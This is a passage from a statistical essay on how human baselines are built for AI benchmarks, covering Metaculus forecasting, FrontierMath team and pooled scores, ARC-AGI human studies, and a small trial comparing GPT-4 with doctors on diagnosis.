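Even the nonsignificant result in late 2024 depends on the type of test. The first three p-values match two-sided tests, but Metaculus reported one-sided tests for the next two seasons. With a one-sided test, the p-value of 0.079 would have been about 0.04, and the professionals' lead would have been statistically significant in all four early seasons.

By contrast, the improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is clear. The gap shrank by almost 19 points, and a drop that large would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times if nothing had changed. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better models, because the questions, the bots and the tools around the models also changed.

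Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) warns that the spring result "should not be confused with a tie". That is correct, but the result is better evidence of near-equality than any of the ForecastBench p-values. The 90% interval runs from about −4.3 to 1.8, so an equivalence test with a margin of five points would succeed. At that margin, one side gives the actual outcome at most about 5% more probability than the other. The interval is less than half as wide as a year earlier, although the number of questions rose only from 93 to 99. Scores varied less from question to question, which suggests that the two teams' forecasts had become more alike.

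*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which covers the latest season, reports a score of −0.26, with no significant difference from the professionals or from the spring result (p = 0.784). This score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is weaker evidence of parity because the p-values imply a much wider interval, from about −7 to 6. An equivalence test with the same five-point margin would now fail.

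Comparing individuals also produces different results from comparing teams. In spring, when the teams were almost level, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, and in summer four did. The spring ranking used total scores, which penalized bots for missing questions. One bot that answered only 71 of the 99 questions came 15th, but its average score was the fifth highest among the top 20. Metaculus regards the team comparison as more rigorous because ranking more individuals makes it more likely that luck will put one of them in the wrong place.

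## FrontierMath: eight teams, 23 problems and four possible human scores

Metaculus merges each team's forecasts into one before it compares people with bots. Because math problems have right and wrong answers, researchers can also pool people by crediting a group with every problem that anyone in it solved. In 2025 the research organization Epoch AI reported both a team average and a pooled score for one competition. The average team solved 19% of the problems, while 35% were solved by at least one team. Adjusting for difficulty raised these figures to about 30% and 52%. The AI model in the comparison solved 22%, so whether it beat people depends on which figure is used as the human baseline.

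### The competition at MIT

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of original mathematics problems, which range from upper-undergraduate to research level. It had 300 problems when the human baseline was measured. About forty people came to MIT for the baseline, some of them undergraduates with strong competition records and others who had or were pursuing graduate degrees. They formed eight teams of four or five, and each team had 4.5 hours for the same 23 problems. They could use the internet and write code, but not use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team.

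Seven of the 23 problems were general ones that a strong undergraduate could attempt. The other 16 were advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Epoch AI wanted to compare reasoning, but models already knew far more mathematics than any one person. It therefore chose problems that needed less background or suited the participants' knowledge, and it concedes that this gave people some advantage.

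About half the members of most teams were undergraduates. The teams generally solved between three and six problems, and their average score was 19%, or 35 correct answers out of a possible 184. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the best AI system on FrontierMath, solved five problems, 0.6 more than the average team. With one fewer, it would have scored 17%, below the teams' average. Epoch AI called the model and the average team "roughly on par" given the sample size, but its *Beyond benchmark scores* later reported only that o4-mini "outperformed the average team of mathematicians".

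The format probably held the teams back. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. The teams had less than 12 minutes per problem, or roughly 50 minutes of one person's time if the members divided the problems among themselves. The model needed 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

The scoring may also have lowered the number of problems that teams solved. Teams earned two points for each advanced problem they solved, one point for each general problem, and an extra point for each of the five categories in which they solved at least one problem. Teams that wanted the $1,000 first prize therefore had good reason to spend time on hard problems they might not finish.

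### Eight attempts at the same problems

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.19 and k = 8, this is 81%. If each team independently had a 19% chance of solving each problem, the eight teams together would have solved about 19 of the 23 problems, but they solved eight.

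The formula fails here because the problems differed so much in difficulty. All 35 correct answers were on the same eight problems, each solved by an average of 4.4 teams, and no team solved the other 15. Extra attempts help little with such a set, because a few are enough for a problem that half the teams can solve, and adding more doesn't solve a problem that is out of reach for every team.

AI models show the same pattern. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five competition problems as o4-mini-medium. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 29% of the main problem set in one run, 43% in at least one of eight runs and 46% in at least one of 32. The formula predicts 94% for eight runs. Another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved produced no correct answers.

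Epoch AI points out that counting a problem as solved when any team solves it makes sense only if guessing almost never works. FrontierMath meets this condition because its answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions. On a two-option item, at least one of eight guessers is right 99.6% of the time, so a pooled score would be meaningless for the detection studies discussed earlier.

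The 35% human score comes from eight attempts, while the model's score comes from one. GPT-5 solved about 45% more problems with eight runs than with one. A similar gain would take o4-mini-medium from five competition problems to about seven, one short of the teams' eight. This is a rough guess because it applies one model's gain to another model and a different selection of problems.

Even without extra runs, the data don't establish that the pooled teams were better. The whole difference is three problems that only people solved, since the model solved none that every team missed. If each of those three had been equally likely to favour either side, all three would have favoured people one time in eight.

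### Reweighting the score by difficulty

The competition had a larger share of research-level problems than the full benchmark, so Epoch AI also estimated how the teams would have done on the benchmark's own mix. Reweighting works by calculating the score separately for each difficulty tier, then averaging the tiers according to their shares of the full benchmark:

0.2 × Tier 1 score + 0.4 × Tier 2 score + 0.4 × Tier 3 score.

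The published totals are enough to work out how many problems the model and the pooled teams solved in each tier, because only one combination fits them.

| Tier | Competition problems | At least one team solved | The model solved | Share of full benchmark | Weight of one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (undergraduate) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 5 points |
| 2 (graduate) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 40% | 13.3 points |
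| 3 (research) | 16 | 2 | 2 | 40% | 2.5 points |

For the pooled teams, the calculation is 0.2 × 4/4 + 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 2/16, or 52%. Applying the same weights to the average team and the model gives the last column below.

| | Competition problems | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 30% |
| At least one team | 35% | 52% |
| o4-mini-medium | 22% | 37% |

The reweighted scores depend heavily on three Tier 2 problems, each of which carries more weight than five Tier 3 problems combined. Between them, the teams solved two of the three. If they had solved only one, the pooled score would have fallen from 52% to 38%. By a standard formula, the unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size from 23 problems to about 14.

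Epoch AI doubted the adjustment because it would give o4-mini-medium 37%, when the model scored 19% on the full benchmark. It suggested this was because the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems were easier than most in those tiers. Luck may also have contributed, since even the textbook interval around the 37%, which is too narrow, runs from 13% to 61%.

The mismatch can reverse the result. On reweighted scores, the model beats the average team by 37% to 30%. If its actual score on the full benchmark replaces the 37%, it loses by 19% to 30%. But that comparison corrects only the model's score. If reweighting exaggerated both scores by the same proportion, the human baselines on the full benchmark would be about 15% and 27%, instead of the estimated 30% and 52%. They could be even lower, because the full benchmark includes many problems outside the participants' fields.

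Epoch AI tried another adjustment, keeping only the eight problems that required no more than an undergraduate background. On those, the model and the average team both scored around 50%, and the pooled teams scored 75%.

### What five correct answers out of 23 can show

The Wilson interval for the model's score of five out of 23 runs from 10% to 42%. It contains the human scores of 19%, 30% and 35% but not the 52%. The 52% is reweighted but the model's five out of 23 is not, so the exclusion isn't reliable evidence that people were ahead. The interval around the model's reweighted score of 37% contains both reweighted human scores.

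The competition therefore can't establish whether the model was better or worse than any of the four baselines. Even if the average team's true score were known to be exactly 19%, a model with a true score of 22% would need to attempt about 1,100 problems to have an 80% chance of a significant lead, more than three times as many as FrontierMath contained. Giving people and the model the same problems makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the human scores are also uncertain because there were only eight teams.

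Epoch AI gave ranges instead of a single baseline. For the competition problems, it estimated human performance at 20–30%, between the average team's score and the pooled score. For the full benchmark, it considered 30–50% the most informative range. The first range is better supported because it describes problems that people attempted, while the second relies on a reweighting that Epoch AI distrusted.

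### When a pooled score is fair

Epoch AI argues for pooling on the grounds that no team had experts in all four advanced fields. A team without a topologist may fail a topology problem that a better-balanced team would solve, so the average understates what a well-chosen team could do. Pooling corrects for this by letting each problem go to whoever has the right knowledge. It is the right comparison for judging whether human experts can solve a problem at all.

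But where several teams have the right expertise, pooling gives people several attempts at the same problem. The seven general problems required no specialist, and the teams together solved six of them but only two of the 16 advanced ones. If every team had solved both of those advanced problems, the average would have risen from 19% to at most 27%, so at least eight points of the gap between the 19% average and the 35% pooled score come from repeated attempts at general problems. Pooling also can't show whether a better-balanced team might have solved advanced problems that all eight teams missed.

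A better measure would average the results on each advanced problem across only the teams that had an expert in its field. The human score would then reflect the right knowledge and a single attempt. A stricter pooling rule, such as the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI's requirement that at least two people solve a task, guards against flukes but still favors the side with more attempts.

### Where models stand now

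Epoch AI predicted that AI would clearly exceed its 30–50% range by the end of 2025. That October, the best single run was still at 29%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later reported a score of 50%, the top of the range, for GPT-5.4 Pro.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has all the problems in Tiers 1–3, with solutions to 237 of the 290 that Epoch AI uses for testing. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others. The difference isn't significant, but its 95% interval of about −5 to 25 points doesn't rule out a sizeable advantage. On Tier 4, a later set of harder problems, the model solved 55% of the problems that OpenAI had not seen and 25% of the others.

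Those scores come from a version of the benchmark with many errors. In October 2025 Epoch AI assumed that at most 10% of problems were faulty. The June 2026 version corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed five, together 43% of the original 300. If the competition problems had errors at the same rate, about ten of the 23 were affected, and some of the 15 that nobody "solved" may have had wrong answer keys. The errors may also help explain why extra runs stopped helping. All the models Epoch AI had tested by October 2025 had together solved 57% of the problems, about the same as the share that later needed no correction.

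Models have since passed all four human scores. Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of the corrected Tiers 1–3, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Errors in the old version are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Even if the teams had correctly solved ten more problems that were marked wrong because of errors in the answer key, their pooled score would have been 18 out of 23, or 78%.

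Reports of AI scores on Tier 4 also mix single and pooled results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) announces a score of 98%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that AI has now solved every Tier 4 problem at least once. This 100% pools different models and runs, just as the 35% human score pools different teams.

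No newer human baseline seems to exist, so people's performance on the corrected problems and on Tier 4 remains unmeasured. Epoch AI's *AI in math*, which lists the organization's mathematics publications from October 2025 to September 2026, doesn't include one.

A newer benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, avoids the choice between average and pooled human scores by using only unsolved problems. Its 68 problems, all associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, were still open in August 2026, so the human score was zero for both a typical mathematician and the whole profession. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them on a budget of $300 per problem, and four other AI systems solved none. The zero is still a poor measure of human ability, because it doesn't show how many mathematicians had seriously tried each problem or for how long.

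## ARC-AGI: "100% solvable by humans" and the success rate of individuals

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, keeps a task only if at least two untrained people have solved it. On that basis, it reports that humans can solve 100% of the benchmark. This figure pools results from many people. On the public part of the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, individual attempts succeeded 42% of the time.

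Each task in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 simple video games, which the foundation calls environments. Each has at least six levels and no instructions, so players must experiment to find out how the game works and what counts as winning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous competition, describes the aim of every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

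### 145 wins in 342 plays

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* (April 2026) describes a study of 458 members of the public at a test center in San Francisco. Participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they beat. About ten people played each game. Each had one attempt and had to complete every level to beat the game. Every game was beaten by at least two people. ARC Prize's earlier launch announcement (2026) shortened this to "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%."

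The foundation published individual results for the 25 public games. People played them 342 times and won 145 times, or 42%. One game accounts for 54 of the plays, and giving every game equal weight raises the figure to 45%. Most players failed in 15 of the 25 games. All ten people who played the easiest game, r11l, beat it, but only two of 14 beat bp35 and two of 12 beat sp80.

Many players who failed a game came close to finishing it. For example, four of the 12 people who failed bp35 completed eight of its nine levels. Across the public games, players completed about 63% of all levels.

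People might have won more often with more time and a different incentive. They had at most 30 minutes, and the $5 bonus rewarded them for abandoning a hard game and trying another. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), half of failed attempts lasted less than six minutes. The foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through many games with little effort.

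The 42% could also be too high, because the foundation counted a play as an attempt only if it lasted more than 30 actions. The report gives an average of about nine games per session but records only 2,893 attempts by 486 people (the blog post says 458, and the report doesn't explain the difference), or about six each. If the missing plays were all early failures, and the same share of plays is missing for the public games, the true success rate would be about 28%.

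### Why the foundation reports 100%

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, it matters whether an untrained person can solve a game, regardless of whether a typical person solves all of them. Accordingly, ARC Prize's core claim is that at least two people, and "typically five or more", beat each game, out of "a small uncontrolled panel of around ten members of the general public". Of the 25 public games, 16 were beaten by five or more people.

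The evidence for this claim is strong, even with so few players. Apart from the easy opening levels, the foundation accepted a level only if random play would complete it less than once in 10,000 tries, so a single win shows that a person can do it. In the Hacker News discussion *ARC-AGI-3* (lairv, 2026), the benchmark's designer, François Chollet, said that many of the testers were unemployed or underemployed and that "it's not like we tested Stanford grad students".

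"Humans score 100%" differs from "100% solvable by humans" because it suggests that somebody achieved that score, when no participant played more than a small fraction of the 135 games. Some readers also objected that a test the average person fails can't be a test of general intelligence. That objection is reasonable if AGI means matching a typical person, but not under the foundation's definition, which covers anything that some human can learn.

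### Selecting games that people can solve

When fewer than two people beat a game, the foundation sent it back to its developer, who studied replays to see where players got stuck. The foundation then revised the game or dropped it. People tested 414 candidates in all, some of which may have been earlier versions of the same game. The benchmark included 135 games.

This procedure guarantees the 100% figure. If people were much worse at such games, fewer candidates would have passed the selection, but humans would still have solved all of those that did.

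Selection also inflates the measured success rates of the games that pass, because a hard game can pass if two people happen to beat it. The next table shows how often a game passes when ten people try it, and what its success rate then appears to be.

| True success rate | Chance that at least two of ten people win | Average observed rate if the game passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 21% |
| 10% | 26% | 23% |
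| 15% | 46% | 25% |
| 20% | 62% | 28% |
| 30% | 85% | 34% |
| 40% | 95% | 42% |
| 50% | 99% | 50% |

A game that 15% of people can beat has a 46% chance of passing, and if it passes, it will look as though 25% can beat it. If it fails and the developer makes a change that doesn't help, testing it on a second group of ten raises its overall chance of passing to 70%.

The selection bias is small for games that at least 40% of people can beat, so it probably inflates the overall 42% only slightly, but the rates for the hardest games could be far off. For bp35, which was won in two of 14 plays, the Wilson interval runs from 4% to 40% even before accounting for selection.

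Testing new players could remove the bias, since their results would not have influenced which games were selected. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the same 25 games. But the study kept only the 144 completed playthroughs, so its data can't provide a success rate.

The 42% also doesn't describe the 55 semi-private games used for models' official scores. The competition uses another 55 private games. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes both private sets as significantly harder than the public games, for people as well as for AI, so the individual success rate on the semi-private games is probably below 42%.

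### From the second-best player to the median

A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it needs, as well as on whether it wins. For each completed level, the score is

(h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human reference. A model that takes twice as many actions as the reference earns 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would earn 1%. The foundation squares the ratio to penalize systems that try everything. Later levels count for more, with level 1 having a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on. Levels that the model doesn't complete score zero.

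At launch, h was the second-best player's action count on each level. The Decoder reported that the foundation excluded the best player to filter out outliers, and Chollet called the second-best result "very achievable". But a model that played like a typical successful person would have scored well below 100%. If that person took 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best player, the model would have scored 44%.

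The second best of ten players is, on average, at the 18th percentile from the top of the population. Depending on who happens to take part, that player falls between about the 4th and 39th percentiles in nine cases out of ten. Players can also get lucky within the game. ARC Prize found a level where an early choice, made before the player could know better, ruled out the shortest solution. Two people who happened to choose well could set a reference that good reasoning alone would not reach.

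In April 2026 the foundation therefore replaced the second-best player with the median player. The median of ten players is also imprecise, since it could fall between about the 30th and 78th percentiles, but one or two lucky runs no longer determine the baseline.

The new reference is the median only among people who completed the level, as *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a system that plays the games, correctly states. With an even number of finishers, the foundation takes the slower of the middle two, so the reference is third place among four or five finishers. Among two or three, it is second place, as it was before the change. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people finished the last level, so the new "median player" on those levels is still the second-best player.

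The foundation calculated the median action count for each level only from players who finished it. In 15 public games, most players never finished the last level, so that level would have had no median if everyone had been counted. Counting only finishers makes the reference more demanding than "median player" suggests. If 40% of players finish a level, the median finisher ranks at about the top 20% of all players.

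### What 100% means for a model and for a person

After the change, a model can score 100% even if it is slightly less efficient than the median human reference on some levels, although ARC Prize said that a score of 100% means it has at least matched the reference on every level. In the same update, the foundation raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would no longer ruin the score of an otherwise excellent game. In a five-level game, a model that earns 115% on each of the first four levels can take almost 20% more actions than the reference on the last one and still score 100%. It must still complete every level, because a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

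A model scores 100% if it beats every game roughly as efficiently as the median person who finished it, whereas 100% for humans means that at least two of about ten people beat each game, with any number of actions. A reader on Hacker News asked what an AI would score if it copied a randomly chosen human player on each game, which would put human performance on the same scale as the models'.

The published results set an upper bound on this score. They show how many levels the ten most successful players of each game completed. If every completed level had earned full credit, the average player would have scored between 59% and 64% on the public games. This is a range because the table doesn't show the remaining players' progress. The actual average must be lower, since many players who finished took more actions than the reference.

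As the blogger momom2 pointed out, the foundation sets the human score at 100% by definition and doesn't report how the average person would score. momom2 estimated that average at 40–80% and called the comparison between 100% and less than 1% "basically p-hacking". That goes too far, because the foundation disclosed its rule and the gap at launch was far too large to result from selection.

### ARC-AGI-1: 64% on average, 99% together

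Average and pooled scores also differ widely on the older benchmarks. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 online workers on the 800 public tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Most received five randomly chosen tasks and had three attempts at each. On average, they solved 76.2% of tasks in the training set and 64.2% in the evaluation set, which is the harder half. Many dropped out, so *H-ARC* also gives a range for the evaluation set, from 56% if they would have failed all their remaining tasks to 69% if they would have solved them all.

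For 790 of the 800 tasks (98.8%), at least one person found the solution. About ten or eleven people tried each task, so this figure benefits from repeated attempts, as the pooled FrontierMath score does. LeGris and colleagues published the average and the pooled score side by side and broke the results down by number of attempts. With two attempts, people averaged 60.2% on the evaluation set, which is the fair comparison for models that get two.

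The study also found large differences between participants. On the evaluation set, 34% solved every task they tried and 17% solved none. If everyone had been equally able, only about 11% of people with five tasks would have solved them all, and fewer than 1% would have solved none. Some of those who solved none had probably given up after a task or two, but dropouts can't explain the high number of perfect scores.

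The human reference for the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 was based on even less data. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that it came from two people, who scored 97% and 98%. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% and 88% on a similar hidden set, well above the average online worker but below both of these people.

### The dispute over ARC-AGI-2

For ARC-AGI-2, 407 people made 13,405 attempts at candidate test grids and succeeded in 62% of them. A task advanced if at least two people solved one or more of its grids within two attempts, and almost a third of the tasks had more than one grid. After selection and validation, people's success rate per grid was 66%. This suggests that selection raised the average by about four points, partly by removing tasks that were too hard and partly by keeping some that had passed by chance.

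In early 2026, critics disputed which figure a model had to exceed to pass the human baseline. The leaderboard showed a human panel at 100%, while the foundation's website gave 60% for the average person. Chollet and colleagues reported 66%, or 75% when they grouped attempts by task, but both figures appear to include training tasks, which are easier. One critic used a chart in their paper to calculate that an average of about 4.8 people out of nine or ten had solved each of the 120 semi-private tasks, on which models compete, or 48% to 53%.

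OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, so whether it passed the average person depended on the choice of baseline. Even with an agreed baseline, 120 tasks were too few to settle the question, because the Wilson interval for the model's score runs from 44% to 62% and includes the human baselines of 48%, 53% and 60%.

Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think then scored 85%, with an interval from 78% to 90%, above every published human average. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8%. Only the pooled human score of 100% is still higher, and a model can at best match it by solving every task.

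### Current scores on ARC-AGI-3

Frontier models scored below 1% at launch. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

These scores depend heavily on the software that connects the model to the game. In the foundation's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup for OpenAI's models also preserves their hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one public game, cd82, with these settings. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. Eight of 11 people had beaten the game.

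GPT-6.2 Astra scored its 100% on the adapted setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, which reverses the order of the two models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes news reports, including its own, for comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the adapted setup with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one.

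The foundation keeps the standard setup because it treats all companies' models alike. The adapted setup seems fairer for a comparison with people, since human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But the best models now beat the average person in either setup. Even 70.3% is above the 64% ceiling for a randomly chosen player, and the model achieved it on harder games.

The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the model used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. It concluded that Astra had surpassed human parity in action efficiency, but did not consider this proof of AGI. In a post that Marcus (2026) reproduces in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the foundation made the broader claim that Astra "surpasses human performance on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels".

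That wording doesn't specify which humans Astra beat. Astra beat the median finisher, so on most levels it also beat more than half of everyone who tried. The 96% doesn't show how often it beat the fastest person on a level. The foundation has that information, because its technical report records the best first attempt on each level as well as the median.

Smaller systems have also improved. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard, using an open-weight model running offline on a single graphics card. The winning entry scored 72.6% in the final results, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

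## Diagnosis tested on six cases: many doctors, few items

ARC-AGI-3 had 135 games and about ten players for each. A well-known comparison of AI with doctors instead had 50 doctors and only six cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial, run in late 2023, that tested whether access to GPT-4, then a leading model, helps doctors diagnose patients. Access did not clearly help, but GPT-4 on its own scored much higher than the doctors, and that secondary result made the headlines.

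### Two questions in one trial

The 26 attending physicians and 24 residents (doctors still in specialist training) each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and a random half also had GPT-4. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored all these parts without knowing the source of each answer. The doctors completed 244 cases in total.

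| Comparison | Median scores | Estimated difference | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors with GPT-4 and doctors without it | 76% and 74% | 2 points | −4 to 8 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 alone and doctors without it | 92% and 74% | 16 points | 2 to 30 | 0.03 |

Goh and colleagues designed the trial for the first comparison. They chose 50 doctors because that gave more than an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point benefit from access, and randomization made the two groups comparable. Given the interval, a benefit much above eight points is unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, correctly notes that this result is not evidence of equivalence.

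A related trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 doctors five cases about treatment and other next steps. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.2, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. This benefit doesn't differ significantly from the 2-point benefit in the diagnosis trial (p = 0.2), so the two results don't establish that GPT-4 helps doctors manage patients but not diagnose them.

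The comparison of GPT-4 with doctors was exploratory. The researchers ran the model three times on the six cases, using a prompt they had refined beforehand, and did not adjust the p-value for multiple tests. A Bonferroni correction for only two tests would lower the significance level to 0.025, and the result would not be significant at that level.

The press nevertheless picked up this result. The New York Times' *ChatGPT Defeated Doctors at Diagnosing Illness* (2024) called the study small, but a photo caption claimed that the chatbot "outperformed all the doctors". The trial compared averages, and scores on single cases overlapped. A quarter of the scores from doctors without GPT-4 were 84% or higher, and a quarter of GPT-4's were 82% or lower. FOX 29's *ChatGPT outperformed doctors in diagnostic accuracy, study reveals* credited ChatGPT with "90% accuracy in diagnosing the conditions".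 The score doesn't measure that, because the final diagnosis was worth at most two points per case, while the next steps were worth up to six.

### Why more doctors would not have settled it

Suppose n doctors and a model all answer the same m cases. For each doctor and case, subtract the doctor's score from the model's. The average of these differences is the model's lead. If both the doctors and the cases are random samples, the variance of the average is

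var = sP/n + sC/m + sPC/(nm).

- sP is the variance between people. It is large if some doctors are much better than others.
- sC is the variance between cases. It is large if the model is far ahead on some cases and level or behind on others. A case that is equally hard for both sides adds nothing to it.
- sPC is the variance of the interaction between people and cases, such as a doctor who does unusually well on a heart case after years of seeing heart patients. It also includes luck in single answers.

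The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √var. Adding doctors reduces the first and third terms of the variance, but only adding cases reduces the second.

Suppose the standard deviations are 5 points between doctors, 10 between cases and about 14 for the interaction, which gives variances of sP = 25, sC = 100 and sPC = 200. The figure for doctors is consistent with the assumptions Goh and colleagues used to plan their trial, but the other two are invented.

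| Doctors | Cases | sP/n | sC/m | sPC/(nm) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 1.0 | 16.7 | 1.3 | ±8.5 points |
| 50 | 6 | 0.5 | 16.7 | 0.7 | ±8.3 points |
| 5,000 | 6 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 | ±8.0 points |
| 25 | 12 | 1.0 | 8.3 | 0.7 | ±6.2 points |
| 5 | 60 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 | ±5.3 points |

Doubling the number of cases narrows the interval by more than a quarter, but doubling the number of doctors barely changes it. Five doctors with 60 cases each give a more precise estimate than 5,000 doctors with six cases each, even though they provide only 300 answers instead of 30,000.

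The table also makes the six-case designs look more precise than they are. Researchers have to estimate the spread between cases from the cases themselves, and with only six, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to about 2.6. At that multiplier, a 16-point lead is significant only if the lead's standard deviation between cases is less than about 15 points. A cruder test counts the cases on which the model beats the doctors' average. If neither side were better, the model would have an 11% chance of winning at least five of the six cases, so it would have to win all six for the result to be significant.

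Goh and colleagues defend using six cases by arguing that no set can cover all of medicine and that medical licensing exams also use small but varied samples. Six was the most that doctors in pilot tests could finish in an hour. The researchers chose the cases from 105 available, aiming for a broad range and leaving out very simple and extremely rare ones. This is a good defence for the randomized test of whether GPT-4 helps doctors, because both groups answered the same cases and the choice matters only if GPT-4 helps more on some than on others. The defence is weaker for the claim that GPT-4 is better than doctors, because the cases that are hard for a model may be quite different from those that are hard for a doctor.

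### An older argument from psychology

Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1973, when Herbert Clark criticized language researchers for testing people on a handful of words and then drawing conclusions about words in general. Their significance tests treated the participants as a sample but the words as fixed, as if no other words were of interest. Forster and Dickinson later simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that accounted for only one of the two samples produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

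Judd, Westfall and Kenny extended the argument to social psychology, where the items are often photographs of faces, in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). Their later review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017), cites a field in which the average study had 80 participants and only 12 items. It also gives the example of an experiment that divides eight very varied items between two conditions. By the review's formula, this experiment would detect a medium-sized effect only about one time in five, even with unlimited participants.

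Judd and colleagues suggest giving different participants different items when each answer takes a lot of effort. If 25 doctors each answered six cases that no other doctor saw, they would cover 150 cases in the same number of hours. With the variances above, the margin would fall from 8.5 to 3.4 points. The model would have to answer all 150 cases, which would take little effort. Most of the extra work would be writing and checking a scoring guide for every case.

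### Running the model again is not the same as adding cases

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave the same six cases to o1-preview, a stronger OpenAI model from 2024. Its median score was 97%, and its estimated lead over the doctors without GPT-4 was 20.2 points (interval −0.4 to 40.9, p = 0.055). This lead was larger than GPT-4's but not significant. One likely reason is that the team ran o1-preview once per case, whereas GPT-4 had three runs. The paper describes o1-preview as performing "comparably" to the doctors on these cases, but its abstract says that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments. The interval is too wide to establish either claim.

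The number of runs had an even clearer effect in another experiment, which used the five cases from the trial on managing patients. In the preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the team ran o1-preview once per case. It led doctors with conventional resources by 49.0 points, with an interval from 31.7 to 66.3. The published version used three runs per case, and the lead was 48.4 points, with an interval from 38.3 to 58.5. The interval shrank by a factor of 1.7, almost exactly the square root of three, as it would if its width depended only on the number of runs.

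Repeated runs measure how consistent the AI model is on those five cases, but not how well it would do on another case. The interval could shrink this way because the statistical model allows some cases to be harder than others for everyone, but has no term for an AI model's lead varying from case to case. The analysis by Goh and colleagues also lacks this term. However, both analyses treat the AI model as one participant among many, which widens the intervals. The intervals could therefore be too narrow or too wide as a guide to how the AI model would do on new cases.

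A very large lead can still be convincing with few cases. By the same calculation as before, the 48-point lead would be significant unless its standard deviation across cases exceeded about 39 points.

### 76 emergency patients and two doctors

Brodeur and colleagues also ran a comparison with many more cases but only two doctors. They gave the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department to o1, the full version of the model, and to two attending physicians in internal medicine. The doctors worked only from the written record available at each of three stages. They and the model could list up to five diagnoses, and two other physicians graded the lists without knowing their source. The table gives the share of patients for whom the list contained the right diagnosis or something very close.

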